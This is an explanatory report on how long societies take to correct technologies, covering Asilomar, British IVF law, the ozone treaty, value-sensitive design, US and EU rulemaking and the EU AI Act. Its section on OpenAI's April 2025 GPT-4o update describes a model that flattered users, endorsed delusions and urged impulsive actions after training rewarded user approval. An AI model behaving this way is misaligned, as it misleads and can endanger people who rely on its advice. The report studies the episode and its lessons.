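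The warning came two years before the first gene-cloning experiment, and the interim rules came less than two years after it. The scientists could act this quickly, despite knowing little, because they were few, had no products on sale to protect, and mostly depended on one funder. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, without waiting for a law. Congress considered at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Other federal agencies used their own powers to make the few private laboratories comply.

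Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, credits the success partly to scientists having resolved the issue before a lasting opposition could form. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, remembered the aftermath as five years of recriminations and anxiety. Environmentalists sued, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a committee to inspect laboratories, and the controversy took up a third to a half of Fredrickson's working hours between 1976 and 1978. So after scientists quickly agreed among themselves, it took several more years to reach agreement with the public.

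Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments, and Berg knows of no documented hazard to public health from the technology. He thinks the people who saw no danger in 1975 were right. Fredrickson argues, fairly, that nobody should judge the conference by what happened later, because the participants couldn't have known it. The case is good evidence that a research community can stop quickly, but because no accidents followed when the work resumed, it provides no evidence that stopping prevented a disaster.

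The organizers also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons, gene therapy and genetically modified crops, which Berg says were still far in the future. Almost everyone at Asilomar wanted laboratory workers and the public to stay healthy, and they disagreed mainly about how much caution that required.

### In vitro fertilisation in Britain

Berg doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could settle a dispute about embryos, in which people's ethical and religious values conflict. He thinks such disputes may need politics and a majority vote. Britain took twelve years to settle one that way.

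The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the joining of egg and sperm in a laboratory, was born in 1978. IVF also gave scientists human embryos to study. In July 1982 the UK government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* reports that the government deliberately chose an outsider as chair, and that doctors and scientists were a minority of the committee's members. The committee considered evidence from about 300 experts and organizations and 695 submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*.

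The committee published its report in July 1984. Its members couldn't agree on when a person's life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* explains that they instead asked the practical question of up to what stage of development it is justifiable to destroy an embryo. They recommended a limit of 14 days, some legal protection for embryos, and a public body to license research and treatment.

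The 14-day limit was easy to apply and, at the time, restricted researchers very little. From about the fifteenth day, an embryo starts to form distinct layers of cells and can no longer split into twins. An American advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979, when scientists still had trouble keeping embryos alive in the laboratory, and *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that two weeks then seemed more than enough.

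In December 1984 Enoch Powell, a Member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban all research on human embryos, and in February 1985 the House of Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. Peter Braude, a scientist who campaigned against the bill, recalls in the Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* that its opponents defeated it by making long speeches until it ran out of time. Meanwhile, the Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional college set up a voluntary authority, which inspected clinics and laboratories and issued licences for years before the law required licences. The government published its plans for a law in 1987, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act passed on 1 November 1990.

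Opinion had shifted by then, largely because researchers could point to a benefit. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, studied parliamentary records and the campaigners' private papers. They cite a 1985 poll in which support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when people heard that it might help eliminate genetic diseases. Five days before the crucial Commons vote in 1990, a London team announced the first pregnancies after testing embryos to avoid such a disease. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the threat of a ban had spurred scientists to develop the test, because Powell kept demanding proof that such work existed.

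Parson's framework fits this case less well, because more knowledge of the risks would not have settled what people owe to an embryo. The committee made progress by finding a question people could answer while still disagreeing about the deeper moral one. Voluntary licensing then provided some control while Parliament argued. This was feasible because there were few clinics and they wanted public approval.

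If Powell's supporters had got their bill to a final vote, Britain might have had a binding law within about seven years of the first birth. Judged by the lag alone, that would have been the better result, but the law would have stopped the research behind a test that many parents wanted.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into commercial use in the early 1930s, mainly in refrigerators and later in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Parson counts CFCs among his hard cases because the mechanism was new and the chemicals were already widely used.

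Governments first responded with partial measures. The United States banned CFC aerosol products in 1977–78, according to *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, and in 1977 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for international research and monitoring. In March 1985, 28 countries agreed in Vienna to share information and work together on regulation if the science clearly justified it. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the Vienna agreement had already given UNEP the power to start negotiating a stricter treaty, so talks could begin at once. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the report.

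The ozone hole gave governments the knowledge they needed, but they could act on it quickly because they had set up a procedure before they knew whether they would need one. It also helped that a CFC molecule does the same damage whoever releases it, so governments could limit production and consumption without predicting how people would behave. They could also correct the Montreal Protocol as they learned more. UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* lists amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, among others, as well as regular scientific assessments and a fund to support the phase-out. By 2010, every country in the treaty had phased out CFCs.

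Even so, the correction took about 80 years, with a recognition lag of 43 years, a decision lag of 13 and an implementation lag of 23. That is longer than the 72 years for leaded petrol in the United States, though the ozone figure covers the whole world. These lags reflect both sides of Parson's framework, since people had the power to change CFCs for more than forty years before they had a reason to, and then decided much faster than they had over lead.

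Parson adds that catching up late counts as success only if the environment does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime. Damage to the ozone layer has proved fairly reversible, because sunlight keeps making new ozone. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery is uneven and not guaranteed. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), though NOAA (2026), the US government's atmospheric agency, attributes this to the weather and says that long-term recovery is on track. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that emissions from chemical manufacturing and space debris could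 delay recovery by up to a decade. The treaty also came too late for anyone whose skin cancer was caused by the extra ultraviolet light. If the damage to the ozone layer had been permanent, the same 13 years of deliberation would now look like a disaster.

### Which uses of AI fit an easier type?

Parson classes AI as loosely defined, so an obvious response is to divide it up by use. Some of the uses look much easier to control than AI as a whole. The computers that run AI models use electricity and water, which are familiar mechanisms of harm that a regulator can measure as it would at a steelworks. Software that looks for tumours in scans can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, and doctors already know how to count both errors. A health regulator can ask for a trial before the software is used, as it would for a new drug.

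Driverless taxis could come to resemble aviation. A few companies run large fleets of similar cars, record near misses, and can correct a fault in every car at once. Everyone also fears the same outcome, a car that kills someone. AI that helps run a power grid might come to resemble aviation too, if engineers add backups that work without it.

Developing the most powerful AI models resembles the risky biology research of the 1970s in some ways. Few organizations can afford it, and a model can do harm before release if its developers connect it to outside computers. But the conditions that made control easy at Asilomar are mostly missing. The NIH could withhold money from biologists, but AI companies raise their own. They also intend to sell what they build, so a pause would cost them far more. Biologists could weaken their bacteria so that almost none would survive an escape, whereas a copied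 AI model works just as well on someone else's computer.

Chatbots that act as companions, tutors or advisers pose what Parson classes as the hard type of risk, which depends on how people respond. Their effects depend on who confides in them, for how long, and what activities this replaces. The dispute over social media and teenagers suggests that researchers could argue about these effects for years, even with millions of users to study.

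AI is hard to divide by use because one model can serve many uses. The same chatbot might draft a letter, comfort a lonely teenager and interpret a blood test. A medical regulator can control a product that a company sells for diagnosis, but may have no authority over a general assistant that people use that way. Rules for particular uses can therefore work fairly well for AI that reads scans or drives taxis, but still leave general-purpose models in Parson's hardest category.

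For such cases, Parson recommends that governments be willing to act before they know exactly which controls they want, and write rules they can tighten or loosen as they learn. The NIH guidelines worked much like this. The agency could revise them without asking Congress, and it eased them within three years. Parson admits that his approach would shift power from elected legislators to technical experts.

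## How long does it take to build a value into a product?

Even if a regulator can revise a rule in a week, engineers still have to build it into a product. They can also start before there is a rule. One method for this is value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the values of the people a product will affect and turn them into technical requirements. Batya Friedman and other human-computer interaction researchers developed it, mainly from the 1990s onward.

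*Relevance of Design for Values*, a course page from the Dutch university TU Delft, presents design for values as a response to the Collingridge dilemma, because people raise moral concerns early enough to affect the design. This addresses only half of the dilemma, because designers who start early still don't know what their product will do once millions of people have it.

### Informed consent for browser cookies

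A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer to recognise the visitor later. Shops can use cookies to remember what is in a basket, and advertisers can use them to follow people from site to site. In 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, describe how a team that included Friedman and the computer scientist Edward Felten tried to improve on this using value sensitive design's three kinds of investigation.

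In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a product affects, which of their values are at stake and how to weigh those values against each other. They include people who never use the product. When a court puts its records online, for instance, the people named in them have more to lose than the lawyers who look them up. For cookies, the team had to define informed consent. It drew on the ethics of research on human subjects and settled on five conditions. A site must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them, be competent to decide, act without pressure, and have a clear chance to say no, including later on.

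A technical investigation examines the technology itself. *Cookies and web browser design*, by Millett, Friedman and Felten, traced how the two main browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, changed over five years from 1995. Users gained more information about cookies and more ways to refuse them. But as of 1999 the default was still to accept all cookies, and neither browser explained what good or harm a particular cookie might do. Internet Explorer also made people decline third-party cookies, those set by a company other than the site they were visiting, one at a time.

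Technical investigations can also produce new designs. The team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. Users could click an entry to see information about that cookie and manage it.

An empirical investigation studies people, through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. While building the browser, the team evaluated its designs and found a problem that the five conditions didn't cover. If a browser keeps asking for consent to trivial things, people may stop paying attention before an important question comes up, or get so annoyed that they give the same answer every time, as people now do when they dismiss cookie banners unread. The team therefore added a sixth condition, minimal distraction. The investigations don't run in a fixed order, since this evaluation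 changed both the software and the team's definition of consent.

Empirical work can also change which value designers put first. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe students in Vienna who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of commonly accepted values, and it named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop. It concluded that they cared most about getting help quickly, and that privacy mattered less to them if they got help in return for their location. This was a classroom exercise, and a law might still require the shop to put privacy first. But a design team working only from a list would not have known that customers might care more about quick help than privacy.

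### From a value to a design requirement

A programmer can't do much with an instruction to "respect autonomy". The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a three-level hierarchy for making such instructions usable. The top level is the value, the middle level consists of norms that specify what respecting it means in a particular setting, and the bottom level consists of design requirements that an engineer can implement and check.

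One example in Delft Design for Values (2018) is the housing of chickens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that hens should have enough living space. European law turned this norm into a requirement that cages built from 1988 onwards give each hen at least 450 square centimetres, about 70% of the area of a sheet of A4 paper. An inspector can check the requirement with a ruler, but a farmer can meet it in full and still keep hens in cages that most people would say are too small.

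The gap arises because nobody can deduce one level from the level above. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European farming-technology project, illustrates this with a system meant to support its users' autonomy. A norm might forbid steering people's decisions, and a requirement might be to show every available option with its pros and cons. Other people could reasonably derive a different norm from the same value, or a different requirement from the same norm.

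Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, shows that how a company interprets a value can change what it has to build. Suppose a company wants its health app to protect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs a database that records what each user has agreed to share and with whom, and an interface for changing those decisions. If privacy means following the norms of the setting, so that medical data may go to a doctor but not to an employer, the company has to establish those norms and build them into how the app shares data. A team that changes its mind about what privacy means after launch may have to rebuild much of the app.

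Values also conflict. A lighter car burns less fuel but has less room for airbags and other safety equipment. Van de Poel describes several ways to handle such conflicts, such as setting a minimum for each value, specifying one of them differently, or inventing a design that avoids the conflict. When the disagreement is between people, designers can look for what Friedman's group calls value dams, features that a small but significant number of people object to so strongly that they may refuse to use the product. Leaving out such a feature is quicker than getting everyone to agree on how much privacy matters. The Value Sensitive Design Research Lab's *Value Sensitive Design Theory & Methods* recounts how the group developed this idea with Microsoft, on a system for sharing code among the company's researchers.

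### The evidence on time and cost

There is very little published evidence on how long this takes. For the cookie project, the best clue is the grant dates. The Value Sensitive Design Research Lab lists one grant on browser security and human values that ran from 1998 to 2002, and another on informed consent online from 1999 to 2001. A National Science Foundation record shows that Princeton University received $267,520 for research on browser security and values between July 1998 and January 2002, probably as its share of the same collaboration. Friedman, Howe and Felten published their account of the Mozilla browser in 2002. A fair guess is that it took three or four years to get from starting work to a prototype. The cost is harder to guess because the grants also covered other research. The result was a proof of concept, so getting it into the browsers most people used would take additional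 years.

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) reviewed 219 papers from 1996 to 2016. Only 17 of them developed a technology using all three kinds of investigation, and only four of those reported going back and forth between them, which is supposed to be the point of the method. The reviewers compared what the projects did, and in what order, but not how long they took.

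Van de Poel finds few good examples of designers working with several values from start to finish and then systematically evaluating the result. He adds that there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. This makes it hard to measure how long building in a value takes. A team can record when it finished the sidebar, but it can't tell when the product began to secure informed consent if nobody can check whether users now give it.

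Industry offers a little more evidence. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, took five years, from 2016 to 2021, to write IEEE 7000, a standard for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. The standard requires companies to set aside time to consult a wide range of people, which produces a lot of material. When students applied the approach to a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, they found 54 ways its platform might harm a value and 63 ways it might promote one. Someone then has to group and rank these, turn them into requirements and look for threats to each.

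Spiekermann and Winkler quote the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, who expected an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and said he would use the approach again. This is the closest their account comes to a figure for the extra effort, but it is one person's estimate of how different the work would be, not how much longer it would take. Spiekermann conducted the interview and was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

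In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, a manager at an Austrian consultancy describes using the standard in a series of workshops on business software with an AI assistant. She reports that the standard helped win the trust of the client's works council, but gives no figures for hours or money. Van Grondelle, Smit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Practitioner-oriented Conceptualization of the three VSD Investigation Types* that value-sensitive design remains hard to apply because its three investigations are not clearly separated. If so, many design teams are still learning the method, and their first attempts would be a poor guide to how long a practised team takes.

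### The same steps for an AI model

AI developers go through a similar sequence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. The process starts with a written statement of intended behaviour, the Model Spec, which plays much the same role as the norms in van de Poel's hierarchy. One behaviour it discourages is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them whether or not they are right.

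Next, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by other models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals rate the answer, and the training process makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, fits the Model Spec and pleases users. OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each signal, which it calls a difficult question.

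The biggest difference between an AI model and the cookie browser is that the model is trained. A programmer who writes code to show third-party cookies in red can be confident that they will appear in red. But a developer who wants a model not to flatter people can only reward answers that seem honest and then check whether the trained model still flatters people, which it may do even if the requirement was clear.

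To check a new model, OpenAI runs it on sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its own experts also talk to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mainly test what a malicious user could do with the model, but also how it answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. People inside and outside the company try to make its most capable models misbehave. If all this goes well, OpenAI gives the model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the existing version. After release it monitors how people use the model and what they say about it.

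### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version praised almost any idea a user proposed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that it had even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

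By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Recognizing the problem took about three days, deciding what to do took hours, and the whole correction was finished within about five days of the first release.

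The ChatGPT update became sycophantic in training, where OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

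Most of the tests did not detect the model's sycophancy. The new version did well on the test questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company weighed their unease against the good test results and user feedback and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

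As with leaded petrol, there was a warning of sorts before the product's release, and the people responsible gave more weight to other evidence. But the correction took days instead of decades. Users could see the flattery. OpenAI had kept the old version and could restore it on its own servers without a recall. Nobody had built a business on the flattering version in three days, and nobody defended it, since flattery went against OpenAI's own Model Spec.

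Even such a short delay can affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in ten of them used the new version before the company withdrew it, that version reached 50 million people, some of whom were asking for advice about their health or marriage.

OpenAI promised afterwards to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when the user figures looked good. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release, and announce small updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI made these promises within about a week of the mistake, so they are better evidence of what it thought had gone wrong than of what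 it did later.

The five-day figure covers only the removal of the new fault. Going back to the earlier version did not produce a model with the right balance between kindness and honesty. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. It noticed the bad update in three days, but took far longer to recognise that people were using the product differently and that its safety work needed to change as a result.

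### How long testing lasts before release

In April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its new models from months to days. According to people the newspaper spoke to, testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. If that is right, a few days of testing would have missed them.

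Firm figures are scarce, though. OpenAI's description of its review process the following month covers each kind of test but does not say how long any of them lasts. "Testing" can also refer to different things. A company may test a model for months during development and let outsiders see the final version for only a few days, so a single number can make its testing look thorough or reckless, depending on which period it measures.

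Longer testing would not necessarily have stopped the flattering update. None of the company's test questions measured sycophancy, so it could have run them for another six months and got the same good results. A longer trial with a small group of users might have helped, but only if it had allowed time for the novelty of being praised to wear off and someone had looked at more than how much people liked the answers. The quickest improvement would have been to take the expert testers seriously, which need not have delayed the release by more than a few days. More time is most useful for finding dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for, as the GPT-4 testers apparently did.

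### What can change in days and what takes years

The table compares how long some corrections took once the product was in use. The corrections are of different kinds, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale.

| What had to change | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A model's standing instructions | GPT-4o system prompt | Hours |
| The version of a model in use | GPT-4o rollback | About a day |
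| A model's trained behaviour | Major updates to GPT-4o | About ten weeks between updates |
| A default setting | Browsers accepting all cookies | Unchanged from 1995 to 1999 |
| Equipment in all new cars | Front airbags in the US | About seven years from the law |

On average, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o's manner every ten weeks, with five major updates in the year after its launch. Any one improvement may have taken longer to develop.

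The cookie default is the surprising row, because engineers could have changed it in an afternoon, about as easily as editing a system prompt. Browser makers probably left it alone because so many websites relied on cookies that a browser refusing them would have seemed broken to its users. Those websites could not have changed how they handled data as quickly. Car makers, by contrast, had to redesign a physical product and its production line, and drivers kept their old cars for years after that.

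A company's business can slow the work in the same way. In the Vienna telemedicine case, the start-up had fixed its business purpose before the ethical analysis began, and its managers were reluctant to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler say that a company with an existing system must be prepared to invest heavily, because the analysis often calls for a different architecture. The company may also have to drop suppliers who won't open their systems to inspection, and build the missing parts itself.

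OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in a day, but the incentive to flatter would take longer to remove because that would mean changing how the company makes money. OpenAI had released that version largely because users liked it, and any company that depends on people coming back has a lasting reason to make its product agreeable. A new test for sycophancy can catch the worst results of that incentive before release.

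## How long does it take to turn a value into binding law?

OpenAI could add a test for sycophancy as soon as it decided to, and drop it just as quickly. A law can require every company to test its products and fine those that don't. But many more people have to agree on a law than on a company's own test, and most laws need several further steps before they change what anyone does.

Suppose a country wants to prevent software used in hiring from rejecting women because of their sex. Officials draft a proposal, which legislators negotiate and pass. The statute probably requires only that the software be fair and accurate, so experts have to write technical standards for measuring both. Companies get a grace period to adapt their products. Finally, an authority needs inspectors who can check the software and impose fines. Drafting, negotiation and enactment fall within the decision lag, while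 standards, grace periods and enforcement mostly belong to the implementation lag.

### How long American agencies take to write a rule

The US Congress often passes a general statute and leaves the details to a federal agency. The agency decides that it needs a rule, plans the work and drafts a proposal. It publishes the proposal for comment and must consider the responses before it publishes the final rule. It may also have to weigh costs against benefits and study the effects on small businesses. A White House office reviews drafts of significant rules and generally has 90 days to do so.

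*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines 16 rules on health, safety, the environment and finance. The rules took just over four years on average to complete, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Four rules from the financial markets regulator averaged just over a year, and four from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven. Officials blamed complicated subjects, changing priorities and layers of review, but some less important rules took nearly as long as major ones or longer. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all agencies.

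GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months) to complete, and the slowest took about 19 years. Only 39 of the 93 months came after OSHA had published its proposal.

People disagree about whether American rulemaking is slow, partly because they start counting at different points. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days from the first notice to the final rule, and treats the very slow cases as outliers. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took about two and a half years from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda,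 and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency.

These figures can all be right, because Cato's leaves out much of the drafting and a median stays the same if the slowest rules take ten years instead of five. The longer count better measures how long people wait for protection, since workers keep breathing the dust while an agency drafts its proposal. Some officials also told GAO that rules on new issues typically take longer than routine ones, so the median is a poor guide to how long a rule on a new technology will take.

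Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those took about 55 months, roughly half as long as the others. Some of the difference may have other causes. Congress may set deadlines mainly for rules that already have support, and it exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

Agencies can also issue a rule faster, without inviting comments first, if they find good cause. In 2012 GAO found that agencies asked for comments afterwards on 63% of the major rules they issued without a proposal, and it has since found a higher share. OSHA has its own emergency procedure, but as of 2012 it had not issued an emergency standard since 1983 because it found the evidence required by the statute too hard to compile. A fast procedure that requires strong evidence is of little use for a new hazard.

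### European laws and the standards behind them

In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each settle on a position, and negotiators then meet in sessions called trilogues to agree on one text. Between 2019 and 2024, laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). *Adoption of OLP acts* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025) reports that laws agreed at first reading made up 86% of the total.

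The European figure looks short beside OSHA's, but the count starts only when the Commission has finished its proposal. A law on product safety usually needs technical standards as well. A harmonised standard describes a way to meet a legal requirement, and authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law. *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, a statement by CEN and CENELEC, two bodies that write these standards, gives an average of 6.1 years from start to finish in 2024, about four times as long as a typical law takes. The Commission takes 1.7 years to prepare and adopt its request for a standard, drafting takes between 3.1 and 4.4 years, and submission and publication take another 1.2.

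CEN and CENELEC published these figures to show that they cause only about half of the delay. They point out that standards without the extra harmonisation checks take only about 2.6 years to draft, and conclude that the checks are the main reason for the difference. That is plausible, but standards that support a law may also be harder to agree on, because companies know their legal position will depend on the wording.

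### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, went through all these stages. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the dates of the negotiations and the revised deadlines.

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its position | 1 year 7 months |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 2 years 7 months |
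| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

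The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Most other software faced few or no new duties. This approach worked for a program with one purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know how customers will use it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. The Council's text covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to it. In June 2023 Parliament went further and proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, arguing that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

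The deal of December 2023 created a separate category for general-purpose models, with two levels of obligations. Most developers have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

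The Council gave its final approval in May 2024, 37 months after the proposal. This was more than twice the average for a law agreed at first reading, but it gave legislators time to cover general-purpose models. At the average pace, the Act would have passed in about September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, with little or nothing about those models, and legislators would have had to start amending it almost at once.

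General-purpose models were a late addition to the AI Act, but their rules applied before most of the high-risk rules that the Commission had planned from the start. Few companies develop such models, one central office supervises them, and developers could rely on a code of practice while they waited for standards. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement of these rules began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

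### Why the high-risk rules had to wait

The Act requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". To meet this requirement, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to decide whose CVs to test the software on, which mistakes to count and how many are too many. A harmonised standard would answer at least some of these questions. Without one, the company has to guess, and an inspector may later disagree.

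The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities put the rules at risk and could have significantly raised the cost of complying. It therefore postponed the rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices.

The averages suggest that the original timetable was unrealistic. If the Commission had started work on the standards the day it proposed the Act and taken 6.1 years, it would have finished in about May 2027, nine months after the first high-risk duties were due. It could not sensibly have started that early, because legislators were still changing the requirements that the standards had to explain.

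ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that industry lobbied hard for the delay and that civil liberties groups accused the EU of weakening people's rights without the usual impact assessment. The official explanation for the delay is convincing for accuracy requirements, because accuracy is hard to test without an agreed method. It is weaker for duties such as keeping records of what a system does, which companies could arguably have begun with less guidance.

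Parliament also insisted on fixed dates. The duties will now begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless legislators vote for another postponement.

Even then, the rules will not cover every system. A company that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Companies tend to update software often, so many systems may lose this exemption fairly soon.

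Enforcement is behind schedule too. By June 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had named the authorities that would inspect products under the Act, according to reporting cited by ComplexDiscovery.

### The ban on nudification apps

The omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties also introduced a new ban within months. The ban covers nudification apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to global outrage in 2026 over non-consensual nudes made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company.

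The omnibus that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 did not include such a ban. In March 2026, Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a negotiating position that did, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, and the omnibus took effect on 27 July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the ban has applied since 2 December. That was less than a year after the public scandal.

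The legislators kept the ban narrow. It covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The consent rule does not cover cartoons, medical images or nudes of people who don't exist. A company breaks the law if it sells a system meant for making the banned material. It also breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with its system and it has not taken reasonable precautions. This second condition matters for general chatbots, whose makers can say they never intended them to produce such material.

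The harm a fake nude does to the woman in it was also easy to recognize without decades of study, and hardly anyone would defend the practice in public. The parliamentary votes suggest wide agreement, though members were voting on the whole package. By the final vote in June, support had fallen to 423, with 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

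Legislators probably saved the most time by adding the ban to the omnibus, an amendment already in negotiation. The omnibus had a firm deadline because they wanted to postpone the first high-risk duties before these began on 2 August. A separate law proposed by the Commission in January 2026 would have passed in June 2027 if it had taken the average 17 months. The Act also already had a list of prohibited practices, so legislators could add to it without designing a new system of fines.

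The ban did not have to wait for a harmonised standard either. Under the European Union text, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The text suggests training models to refuse requests for it and filtering their output. This leaves companies and regulators to argue later over how much prevention is sufficient. A campaigner quoted by ComplexDiscovery fears that victims will struggle to meet the requirement that the person in the image be identifiable. The ban is only days old, so nobody can yet tell how well it works.

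It also looks much slower if the count starts with the first warning. In June 2019 the maker of DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, withdrew it after press reports. Anyone who read those reports could have foreseen the problem. Counted from then, the decision lag was about seven years, and the AI Act passed during that time without a ban. The Grok scandal made legislators act on a known harm, as disasters have often done with other technologies.

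### How long a bill takes in the US Congress

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that several measures in Congress took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, with the longest taking 664 days. The cases come from a collection of 684 federal documents on AI, which includes both proposals and enacted laws.

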